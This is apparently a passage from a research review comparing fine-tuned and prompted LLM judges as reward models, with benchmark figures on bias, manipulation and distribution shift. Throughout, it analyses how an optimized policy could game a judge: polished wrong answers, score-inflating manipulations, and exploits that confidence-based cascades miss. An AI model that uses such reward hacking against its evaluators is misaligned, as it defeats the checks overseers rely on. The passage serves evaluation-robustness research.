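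The fine-tuned judges' performance fell less when the data changed than when the task changed. JudgeLM scored almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat both. Auto-J, which was trained on both comparison and grading, was also the only one of the three comparison judges to come close to GPT-3.5 at grading. This fits the results from Prometheus 2 and FLAMe, where more varied training produced more adaptable judges.

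None of the four had learned to judge multi-turn conversations. On MT-Bench, which contains them, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

On the PandaLM test, Zhu and colleagues had measured GPT-4 at 66.5%, well below JudgeLM-33B. In the newer study, GPT-4 reached 75.8%, slightly above JudgeLM-33B's earlier score. The two groups probably used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts, but JudgeLM-33B's lead over GPT-4 was evidently not stable.

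### Wrong answers that look better

To test whether superficial features sway judges, Huang and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers that Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing preference data. For the other 319, which are adversarial, Zeng and Yu's team looked for wrong answers with some surface appeal.

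The largest adversarial set, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. Zeng and colleagues made them as follows:

1. They took an instruction and searched the same dataset for another that was closely related but asked for something different. If the original asked for ways to clean with vinegar, the neighbour might ask for ways to cook with it.
2. A weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction.
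3. For the wrong answer, they used the dataset's existing answer to the neighbouring instruction, which came from a stronger model or a person.
4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two answers in both orders, giving eight verdicts. The researchers threw out the pair if most of the verdicts were right.
5. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand.

The wrong answer in a Neighbor pair is therefore usually the better written one, but people can still tell which answer is right. Two expert annotators agreed 95% of the time on a sample of 60 adversarial pairs.

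GPT-4 scored 64.2% on Neighbor, where guessing would score 50%. Among the fine-tuned judges, JudgeLM scored 23.1%, Prometheus-7B 22.4%, Auto-J 20.9% and PandaLM 16.5%. These judges preferred the wrong answer about four times out of five, so a policy optimized against them could raise its score by writing polished answers to slightly different questions.

However, the filtering step exaggerates the failure. It removed the pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly, so any judge with similar preferences can be expected to score below 50% on the rest. PandaLM, the worst of the four, was trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT.

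Some prompted general models had the same problem. Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat barely beat chance on the adversarial sets, even with improved prompts. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat is ten times the size of JudgeLM-7B and was not trained as a judge. GPT-4's advantage therefore seems to have come from its capability, not from the fact that it wasn't fine-tuned as a judge.

GPT-4 improved with a better prompt. Its 64.2% came from a plain request to pick the better output. (The GPT-4 scores in the two LLMBar studies are identical on all five sets, although the studies name different versions of the model, so the later study may have reused the earlier figures.) Adding a few general rules, such as putting honest execution of the task first, raised the Neighbor score to 78.7%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and reference answer before judging, it reached 85.4%, a gain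 of 21 points without any training, though it still misjudged about one pair in seven.

### New criteria and new prompts

A prompted judge should also be able to switch from judging general quality to judging one aspect, such as safety. Huang and colleagues tested this on several datasets, with prompts adapted to each aspect. GPT-4 detected invented facts in answers to questions 72.5% of the time, compared with 58.3% for Auto-J and 47.9% for Prometheus-7B. On toxic chat messages, GPT-4's accuracy was 94.5%, Auto-J's was 87.4% and Prometheus-7B's was 77.1%. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, GPT-4 picked the better response in 98.8% of the pairs and JudgeLM in 82.5%.

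The researchers then gave Auto-J and Prometheus their original, general prompts again. On factual errors and toxicity, the scores hardly fell, and several rose. The researchers concluded that the judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions and were ignoring the new criterion. But on SALAD-Bench, Auto-J scored 71.8% with its original prompt and 86.9% with the safety prompt, so at least one fine-tuned judge was still responding to part of its instructions.

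Attempts to improve the fine-tuned judges through prompting mostly failed. When told to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their trained format and gave the verdict first. Worked examples in the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. General models did respond to prompting, but not always for the better. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test from 64.4% to 70.0% and GPT-4's from 75.8% to 77.1%, but worked examples lowered GPT-4's to 64.9%. Someone who edits a prompt to block an exploit still needs to check that the edit hasn't made the judge less accurate on other inputs.

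Recent studies support the claim that frontier models can apply unfamiliar criteria. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), legal experts and general models judged the same items using a legal rubric. Cohen's kappa with the experts was 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because its errors were balanced, with about 1.3 wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance, compared with over 3 for Gemini and Claude. A developer choosing a judge to optimize a policy against might prefer Gemini because of this imbalance, since at a similar level of agreement a stricter judge makes fewer wrong acceptances for the policy to exploit.

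*EvilGenie* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could recognize reward hacking in solutions to programming problems, which is the ability most relevant to exploitation. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the hacks the researchers knew of. They warn that other groups have had less success and that hacks are probably harder to detect in large codebases. The study measured only detection and did not train a policy to get past GPT-5.

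### The classifier argument

Huang and colleagues explain all these failures in the same way. They argue that fine-tuning on one task with one template turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four judges' training sets:

- Vicuna-7B, trained to write its verdict as text
- Vicuna-7B with its text output replaced by a new layer that directly outputs a class or a score
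- DeBERTa, a much older type of model that can't write text and is about 20 times smaller

The three judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, and they also performed about equally on the PandaLM and Prometheus tests. DeBERTa fell behind only on the Auto-J test, possibly because many of that test's examples were too long for it. If the language model's general abilities mattered, the first judge should have won. So a small classifier could learn nearly everything there was to learn from these training sets.

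The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts using the F1 score, where 100 means identical verdicts. On the JudgeLM test, any two of the three scored between 83 and 85, but each scored only about 65 with GPT-4. On the Prometheus test, the three judges' grades correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at about 0.63.

Some of this agreement is expected, since all three models were trained on the same labels. But they agreed with one another more than with the correct labels, where their F1 scores were between 68 and 72, so they must have shared many mistakes, even though one had a completely different architecture. This suggests that a second judge trained on the same data would be a poor check on the first, because an exploit that works on one is likely to work on the other.

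Judges with similar test scores may still work differently, and DeBERTa was less biased toward polished answers. It outscored all four published judges on every adversarial set in LLMBar, although it scored above 50% on only one set. Huang and colleagues suspect that language models learn to prefer fluent, wordy text because they are trained to produce it. If so, superficial bias would be partly a property of language models in general, including prompted ones.

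*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives stronger evidence for the classifier argument because it tests the same models before and after fine-tuning. The judges read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt and identify the step where the error occurred. Fine-tuning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5.5% accuracy to nearly 100%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 51.4% to nearly 100%. The researchers then altered the records but left the erroneous step unchanged. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning lost 4.5.

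Whenever the fine-tuned judges changed a correct answer to a wrong one, they chose a step after the error, usually towards the end of the record. They had apparently learned to use the point where the agent's written reasoning stopped as a cue. A test set built like the training data would never have revealed this, because there the cue coincides with the correct answer. An optimizer that could vary the cue could easily control the verdict.

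### How far size and age explain the results

The four fine-tuned judges in the 2024 study came from 2023 and had 7 or 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 was much larger, which could explain its lead. GPT-4 had also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test and written the graded answers in Prometheus's, so its 84.2% on the JudgeLM test partly measures whether one version of GPT-4 agrees with another. That agreement can't fully explain the lead, because GPT-4 also led on the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, which have human labels.

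Prompting compares less well with fine-tuning when the models are the same size. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B into Prometheus 2 made it a much better grader, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar effect on consistency. On a measure of inconsistent verdicts, where lower is better, the fine-tuned judge M-Prometheus-3B scored 0.245, while its base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored 0.530 with a prompt alone. However, a small model that fine-tuning has made more consistent on one test can still rely on an irrelevant cue in another.

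A team choosing a judge can usually consider models of different sizes. If the options are a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and a prompted frontier model, the frontier model's size is part of what the team is paying for. But the team can't credit the frontier model's advantage to prompting, or expect the same advantage from a small open model given the same instructions.

### Current judges on harder tests

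Since 2024, fine-tuned judges have caught up with frontier models on some tests but remain far behind on others. The table below compares the best fine-tuned judge with the best prompted frontier model in three studies.

| Test | Score from guessing | Fine-tuned judge | Prompted frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, overall | about 25% | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, 84.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.5% |
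| RewardBench 2, Focus | 25% | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, 98.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 92.1% |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 25% | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, 77.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.8% |
| JudgeBench | 25% | FARE-20B, 64.3% | GPT-5, 84.9% |
| When2Call | 25% | FARE-8B, 80.3% | GPT-5, 75.8% |
| IF-RewardBench | 0 | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, 0.133 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.513 |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a judge can find the one good answer among four. The leader is Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a discriminative reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scores 98.4% on Focus, a part of the benchmark based on LLMBar, in which the wrong answers respond to slightly altered instructions. That score is striking because the 2023 judges preferred such answers to the correct ones. Focus is probably easier than LLMBar because it omits the filtering against ChatGPT, but fine-tuning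 clearly doesn't have to produce this weakness. Most of the top scorers on *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) are also trained classifiers.

JudgeBench has harder pairs, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, and the version in the table counts a verdict only if it is right with the two answers shown in both orders. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained the FARE judges on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of evaluation. For each example, the model wrote several judgments, and the researchers trained it on one that reached the correct verdict. FARE-20B scored about 5 points higher on JudgeBench than gpt-oss-20b, the open model it started from, which closed a fifth of the gap to GPT-5. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 70.3% with no training as a judge, so here extra size helped more than fine-tuning did. But on When2Call, a test of whether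 an AI system uses software tools correctly, the 8-billion-parameter FARE, whose training data included many deliberately broken tool calls, beat GPT-5.

In IF-RewardBench (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), judges rank about seven answers by how well they meet a list of requirements. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scored 0.133 and M-Prometheus-14B only 0.020. One model wrote all the answers to any given instruction, so differences in style gave the judges little help, which may be why Skywork did so badly despite excelling on RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to poor generalization. The procedure favoured the general models, which compared every pair of answers, while the reward models scored each answer once. The high scores came from frontier models, while a prompted Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized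 open model, reached only 0.129 even with that advantage, no better than Skywork.

The gap on JudgeBench may also be smaller than the table suggests. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) measured Skywork-Reward-V2-8B at 76.4% and a prompted Qwen3-32B at 61.5%, though the Qwen model could write only 64 tokens per verdict, which left little room for reasoning. Guessing would score 50% in this version, but the reward model scores answers separately, and swapping their order almost never changes its verdict. Its accuracy in both orders should therefore be close to 76%, about 9 points below GPT-5, if the two selections of questions are equally hard.

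In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter judge on discussions between several strong models and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The judge reached 68.0% in both orders. They also found that specialized judges with up to 70 billion parameters did not consistently beat general open models, but they tested no frontier models.

Fine-tuned judges have closed the gap with frontier models on ordinary preferences and on tasks their training covered well. Frontier models still lead when the judge has to solve a hard problem or check unusual requirements. The newest frontier model in these head-to-head results is Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models have since appeared, so that lead could now be larger.

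Frontier models also vary in how well they judge, and a model that is better at writing answers is not always better at judging them. *RankJudge* (2026) rates judges of multi-turn conversations on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1959 and GPT-5.5 scored 1867, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1510, lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A judge that leads a benchmark may not work best in training, either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to label training data. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B had the best score on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments its scores led to much worse models.

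### CascadedEval and confident mistakes

Huang and colleagues wanted to keep fine-tuned judges, which are cheap and accurate on familiar cases. They proposed CascadedEval, in which a fine-tuned judge evaluates every case and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half on which the first judge is least confident. This halves the cost of calling GPT-4.

The method measures confidence from the probabilities that the judge gives to possible next tokens as it writes its verdict. For each token, it calculates the entropy

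H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It then averages H over the tokens in the output. If a judge puts 99% on one verdict and 1% on another, H is about 0.06. If it is split evenly between them, H is about 0.69. A low value means high confidence. Finally, the method subtracts the average entropy of the base model on the same text:

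uncertainty = H(fine-tuned judge) − H(base model)

The subtraction is meant to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning, as a sign that the case lies within the judge's training.

With JudgeLM-7B as the small judge, sending half the cases to GPT-4, chosen by confidence, raised average accuracy over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, the midpoint between the two judges' accuracies, so choosing by confidence added roughly 3 points. The largest improvement was on SALAD-Bench, from 82.8% to 96.4%.

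JudgeLM still made many errors on the half of cases where it was more confident, which were not passed to GPT-4. It was wrong on about 8% of these cases in the SALAD-Bench pairs, 20% in the PandaLM test and 44% in the Auto-J test. These errors lower the average a little on a fixed test set, but they are the cases that matter most in an optimization loop.

Suppose a policy has found a pattern of bad answer. Let c be the share of these answers that the small judge keeps for itself, a the share of those that it accepts, and b the share of the rest that GPT-4 accepts. The pattern's average reward is

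c × a + (1 − c) × b

If the small judge accepts 90% and GPT-4 accepts 5%, a pattern that the small judge usually scores with low confidence (c = 0.1) earns about 0.14, while one that it accepts with high confidence (c = 0.9) earns about 0.82. The cascade would catch the first pattern but miss the second, so reinforcement learning would steer the policy toward the second.

The method always sends half of the cases to GPT-4, so GPT-4 would still receive half the outputs of a policy that had collapsed into a single exploit. A fixed confidence threshold might send none of them. But subtracting the base model's entropy could make some exploits look safer. If an odd string makes the base model uncertain but not the fine-tuned judge, the formula treats the case as one that fine-tuning covered especially well.

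None of these studies trained a policy against a cascade, but there is evidence that confidence is least reliable on the kinds of outputs that optimization would favor. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an evaluation in which guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful, tended to be overconfident, and more so on jailbreak attempts and on responses from different models.

Nandakishore built a cascade with a weaker small judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that picks answers by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 to 40 percentage points. A correction fitted on separate questions from the same benchmarks removed most of this overconfidence. But to keep 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy, the cascade had to pass 92% to 100% of cases on to that judge, and passing on the same number at random worked about as well.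 The small judge was close to guessing on most of the tests, so this is an extreme case, but it does show that halving the cost depends on having a small judge that is already good. The correction also relied on questions like those in the test, and a developer would not have examples of an exploit that no policy had yet found.

A developer could partly address this weakness by also sending GPT-4 a random sample of the answers that the small judge accepts with confidence. If a policy relied on one exploit, checking 5% of 1,000 such answers would send the larger model about 50 copies of it. This would reveal the problem only if the larger model rejected them, and GPT-4o did not always reject the master keys.

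## The case that other properties matter more than the kind of judge

A third position is that a judge's size, base model, prompt wording and answer scale are better guides to how easily an optimizer could fool it than whether it is fine-tuned or prompted, because judges of the same kind differ so much. If that is right, a developer has to test the exact judge and prompt that will do the scoring.

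### Ten judges under manipulation

The most direct evidence is a 2026 comparison of ten judges under seven kinds of manipulation. The researchers sorted the judges into open general-purpose models, models tuned for judging, and models with stronger reasoning or inference abilities. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10 and then scored a manipulated version of it.

A manipulation can also change how good the answer is, so the researchers corrected for that. An automatic measure rated the quality of both versions from 0 to 1, usually by comparing them with a reference answer. The gain from the manipulation was then

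gain = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in quality)

If an answer's score rises from 5 to 8 and its quality stays the same, the gain is 0.3. The success rate is the share of answers with a gain above zero, and the mean gain is the average gain over all answers.

| Judge or group | Success rate (%) | Mean gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose group | 75.6 | 0.133 |
| Judgment-tuned group | 75.5 | 0.277 |
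| JudgeLM-7B | 76.7 | 0.246 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.3 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | lowest of the ten |
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 0.256 |

Manipulation succeeded almost equally often against the fine-tuned judges and the general-purpose ones. But the average undeserved gain on the ten-point scale was about 2.8 points for the fine-tuned judges and 1.3 points for the general-purpose ones.

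The groups are small, and individual judges don't follow the averages closely. The fine-tuned JudgeLM-13B had the lowest attack success rate, and its mean gain was well below that of gpt-oss-120b, which was not tuned for judging. The study's open general-purpose models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the equal success rates are mainly evidence about small models. They don't show that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge is as hard to fool as a frontier model.

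### How often and how much

The two measures rank judges differently because the success rate ignores the size of a gain. An undeserved gain of half a point counts as much as one of seven points. If a manipulation lowers the quality by 0.02 and the judge's score doesn't change, the gain is +0.02, and the rate can count even that as a success. A judge like GPT-5, which often makes small errors of this sort, does badly on the rate and well on the mean.

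For a loop that keeps the top-scoring answer, the size of the gain matters more. Suppose four sound answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a flawed answer deserves a 4. GPT-5's average gain of 1.2 points would lift the flawed answer only to 5.2, and it needs more than 4 points to beat the 8. One of the seven manipulations gave gpt-oss-120b a mean gain of 0.86, which is close to the full range of the scale. A gain that large would put the flawed answer on top nearly every time.

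Even the mean gain can mislead, because an optimizer can settle on whichever manipulation works best. One manipulation succeeded against JudgeLM-13B 26.7% of the time, and another succeeded 95.8% of the time. A search that found the second would keep using it, however good the judge's average was. The judge's worst result among the manipulations an optimization loop can reach is more informative than its average. All seven manipulations were deliberate attacks, so an ordinary policy might never produce some of them.

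In reinforcement learning with GRPO, small gains in score can matter as much as large ones, because the algorithm divides by the spread of scores within the group. If seven answers score 6 and a flawed eighth scores higher, the flawed answer's advantage is about +2.65, whether it scores 7 or 9. GPT-5's frequent small errors could therefore steer a policy as strongly as another judge's large ones when the other answers are nearly tied. The size of the gain matters again when the other scores are spread out.

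### Eighteen judges and twelve biases

Zhou and colleagues made a second, independent comparison, using ordinary biases instead of attacks. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked and added a misleading cue. For most biases, a language model rewrote the pair so that the worse answer had the attractive feature, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, and the better answer lacked it. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

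Among seven prompted judges, the share of overturned verdicts ran from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Among eleven fine-tuned judges, it ran from 11.4% for two Skywork-Reward-V2 models to 42.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. The simple averages are about 19% and 25%, so the gap between the kinds is roughly a quarter of the spread within either one. (Seven of the fine-tuned judges are discriminative, and their figures cover only the nine biases that apply to a judge that scores answers one at a time.)

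Zhou and colleagues still conclude that general-purpose judges are more robust, and suggest that this is due to their greater capacity and knowledge. That explanation is about model size. All the fine-tuned judges have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, while the four best prompted judges are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2, which were among the strongest models of 2025. The two small prompted judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had 22.2% and 26.9% of their correct verdicts overturned, which is in the middle of the range for the fine-tuned judges.

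One of the Skywork models is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which allows a closer comparison. The nine biases that apply to both models changed about 21% of the prompted Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the fine-tuned version's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure on the same nine was about 8.5%. In this case, fine-tuning removed most of the difference between a small open model and a frontier model of early 2025.

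### Separating size from training

The 2024 comparison that favoured GPT-4 also mixed the effects of model size and judge training. Separating them would require testing a small model and a large one, each with and without that training.

The success rate of manipulation was 14 points lower for JudgeLM-13B than for JudgeLM-7B, and the mean gain was almost a third lower, although both models were trained with the same method. Size is the most likely reason, but two models from one family can't establish a trend, and gpt-oss-120b did worse on both measures than JudgeLM-13B despite being about nine times as large. The researchers also didn't test Vicuna, the model JudgeLM was fine-tuned from, so the low success rate of manipulation against JudgeLM-13B could come from its training as a judge or from Vicuna itself.

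*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares six fine-tuned judges with the models they were tuned from. In one test, a single model wrote all the answers to each question, much as a single policy does in a training run, and the paper measured how often each judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Five of the six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their base models. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, changed 75.7% of its verdicts, against 68.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. M-Prometheus-3B, tuned from the same model, changed 49.0%, so whether fine-tuning helped depended on the training recipe.

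Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model with no judge training, was more consistent than all six fine-tuned judges. It was inconsistent 38.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the best of the six, which has 8 billion parameters. Size was also a poor guide to consistency, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 was slightly less consistent than the 4-billion one, and Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent than Qwen2.5-3B. These results favour starting from a recent base model. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because a consistent judge can still accept a worthless answer whichever position it is in.

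The clearest evidence on training recipes comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways, keeping the size and starting model fixed. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that a misleading cue overturned.

| Training given to Qwen2.5-7B | Overturned verdicts (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None, prompted | 26.9 |
| Generative judge, ordinary preference data | 20.7 |
| Generative judge, with examples of bias | 10.8 |
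| Discriminative judge, ordinary preference data | 33.3 |
| Discriminative judge, with examples of bias | 12.2 |

The added examples were wrong answers that displayed one of the biases, mostly from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on ordinary data could make a model either better or worse than the version without fine-tuning, but adding the examples of bias made both designs much more robust. The discriminative judge trained on these examples also used a different training objective, but adding them under the original objective still cut its figure from 33.3% to 14.4%.

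These numbers overstate the protection against new weaknesses, because the training examples covered the same kinds of bias as the test. Even so, fine-tuned judges of the same size can differ widely, with one 7-billion-parameter model at 33% and another at 11%. None of the comparisons here includes a frontier model fine-tuned for judging, so they can't show whether the same training would help a much larger model.

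### The wording of the prompt

The 2026 comparison of ten judges also tested whether the prompt affects how easily judges are manipulated. Four small open models, all prompted, chose between a manipulated translation and a reference translation using three common prompt templates. The "vanilla" template does little more than ask for a choice. Google Vertex adds criteria and requires an explanation, and Arena-Hard does both and also has the judge write its own answer first.

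The table shows how often each judge failed to choose the reference under one of the manipulations. The last column gives results for a prompt the researchers optimized, tested on five of the original six language pairs.

| Judge | Vanilla (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Google Vertex (%) | Optimized (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
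| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 1.7 |

Under one manipulation, switching from the vanilla prompt template to Arena-Hard raised Mistral-7B's failure rate from 37.5% to 96.3% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's to zero. Under another, Arena-Hard lowered Mistral-7B's failure rate from 40.8% to 1.7%. These changes are larger than most differences between fine-tuned and prompted judges, and no template was safest for every judge.

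The researchers built the optimized prompt by starting from Arena-Hard and changing one component at a time, such as the role or the criteria, keeping each change that lowered the failure rate. They tested these changes with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge, on one language pair and one manipulation. The final prompt worked well for the other three models, but on the new language pairs OpenChat-3.5 did worse with it than with any of the standard templates, so a prompt can apparently be overfitted too, even when no weights change.

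Changes to a judge's instructions that keep the meaning the same have smaller effects. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 prompted judges on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions, such as asking whether a statement is factually correct or whether it is accurate. Because a judge can also disagree with itself by chance, the study ran each wording twice and measured how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repeats. Rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 percentage points when the judge chose the more relevant passage, 4.5 when it chose the better response, and 5.7 when it checked a fact.

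Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size did not predict this effect among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But on all four tasks, agreement rose with size, both between wordings and between identical repeats. On factual questions, for example, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a rewording rose from 85.2% to 88.8% to 95.2%.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, though the test covered only ten questions and two judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), prompt changes moved a judge's scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and answering model. The size of the effect depended on the pairing, and on hard questions its direction did too.

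There is also evidence that prompts matter less. Several alternative prompts barely changed the consistency of Qwen3-4B in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, although that was the only model tested this way. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, compared GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three fine-tuned judges of about 7 billion parameters. They report that a detailed prompt lowered the scores overall but left the relative penalty for biased answers about the same. (Three of them also worked on the comparison of ten judges, and they are a different group from the one that studied overoptimized reward models.)

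The test answers make that result hard to interpret. Each biased answer had to score at least 9 with a GPT-4o judge to enter the test, yet GPT-4o then gave the answers with factual errors an average of 4.00. Something changed the judge's verdicts a great deal between selection and testing, possibly the prompt.

In an optimization loop, the judge's prompt normally stays fixed, so a policy can't directly exploit the judge's sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity still matters to whoever chose the judge, because a low false-positive rate measured under one prompt may not hold after someone rewrites it. Apart from the one by Gao and colleagues, these studies tested only prompted judges for sensitivity to wording. Fine-tuned judges that ignore changes to their instructions, as some did in the 2024 study, could be steadier under rewording for the same reason they are harder to redirect.

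### The scale the judge answers on

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the instruction had a much larger effect when the judge gave a rating from 1 to 5 than when it chose between two options. When judges rated how well a summary held together, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points, three times the drop on factual questions. When the researchers grouped ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points, so nearly three-fifths of the original drop came from using five ratings instead of two. In most of the disagreements, the rating changed by a single point.

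Of the 16 judges whose results were steady enough to interpret on all four tasks, 14 lost the most agreement on the five-point scale. A developer could get a steadier judge by asking for a yes or no instead, whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted.

That steadiness comes with drawbacks in a training loop. With only two possible scores, more groups of answers tie, and a tied group gives GRPO no learning signal. A yes-or-no judge also can't give a doubtful answer partial credit, so a flawed answer that it accepts earns the full reward. Stability is also separate from accuracy. A judge that accepted a lone colon as correct under both wordings would get a perfect score for agreement.

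## Do fine-tuned judges keep working on outputs unlike their training data?

A developer can keep the judge's prompt and scoring scale fixed throughout a training run, but the run is meant to change the outputs being scored. Those outputs therefore move away from the judge's training data, even if no one is trying to exploit the judge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed the fall in their gold scores mainly to this drift, which statisticians call covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the right verdict for each input stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere fits best on the kinds of answers in its training data, much as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve is close to the curve only there. Even unlimited preference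 data from the starting policy therefore wouldn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

If a fine-tuned judge has learned cues that hold only in its training data, its accuracy should fall as the policy improves, and fall faster than a prompted frontier model's. Supporters of fine-tuning can reply that developers can retrain the judge. The failures on other judging formats and on LLMBar don't show whether accuracy would fall this way during a training run, because those tests changed the task or used answers chosen to mislead. In a training run, the task stays the same and the answers gradually improve.

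### Replacing the models that write the answers

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Nine open models attempted each problem 20 times. Older or smaller models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, succeeded in about 25% of attempts, and newer or larger ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, in about 45%. The weaker group stands for the models that exist when a developer trains a judge, and the stronger group for those released later.

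Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by preferring one model's style. A verdict counts only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders, as on JudgeBench, so guessing would score 25%.

The judges started as Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o wrote several reasoned judgments of each training pair, some reaching the right verdict and some the wrong one. The researchers then used three training recipes:

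- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the judge imitates the correct judgments
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one on the same pair
- SFT and DPO together, with equal weight

They trained an "old" judge on about 70,000 examples from the weaker generators and a "retrained" judge, from scratch, on a similar number from the stronger ones. Three tests compare them:

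- **Future-proofing:** the old judge's accuracy on answers from the stronger generators, minus its accuracy on answers from the weaker ones.
- **Backward compatibility:** the retrained judge's accuracy on answers from the weaker generators, minus the old judge's accuracy on the same answers.
- **Question generalization:** a judge's accuracy on new questions, minus its accuracy on questions from its training set, with fresh answers in both cases.

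The table gives the results in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. It also shows the gain from retraining, which is how much more accurate the retrained judge is than the old one on answers from the stronger generators.

| Judge | Future-proofing | Gain from retraining | Backward compatibility | New questions, old judge | New questions, retrained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
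| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
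| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

Every old judge lost accuracy on answers from the stronger generators, but neither size nor recipe predicts how much. Mistral-24B had both the smallest and the largest drop, depending on the recipe. Singh and colleagues recommend measuring the drop separately for each model.

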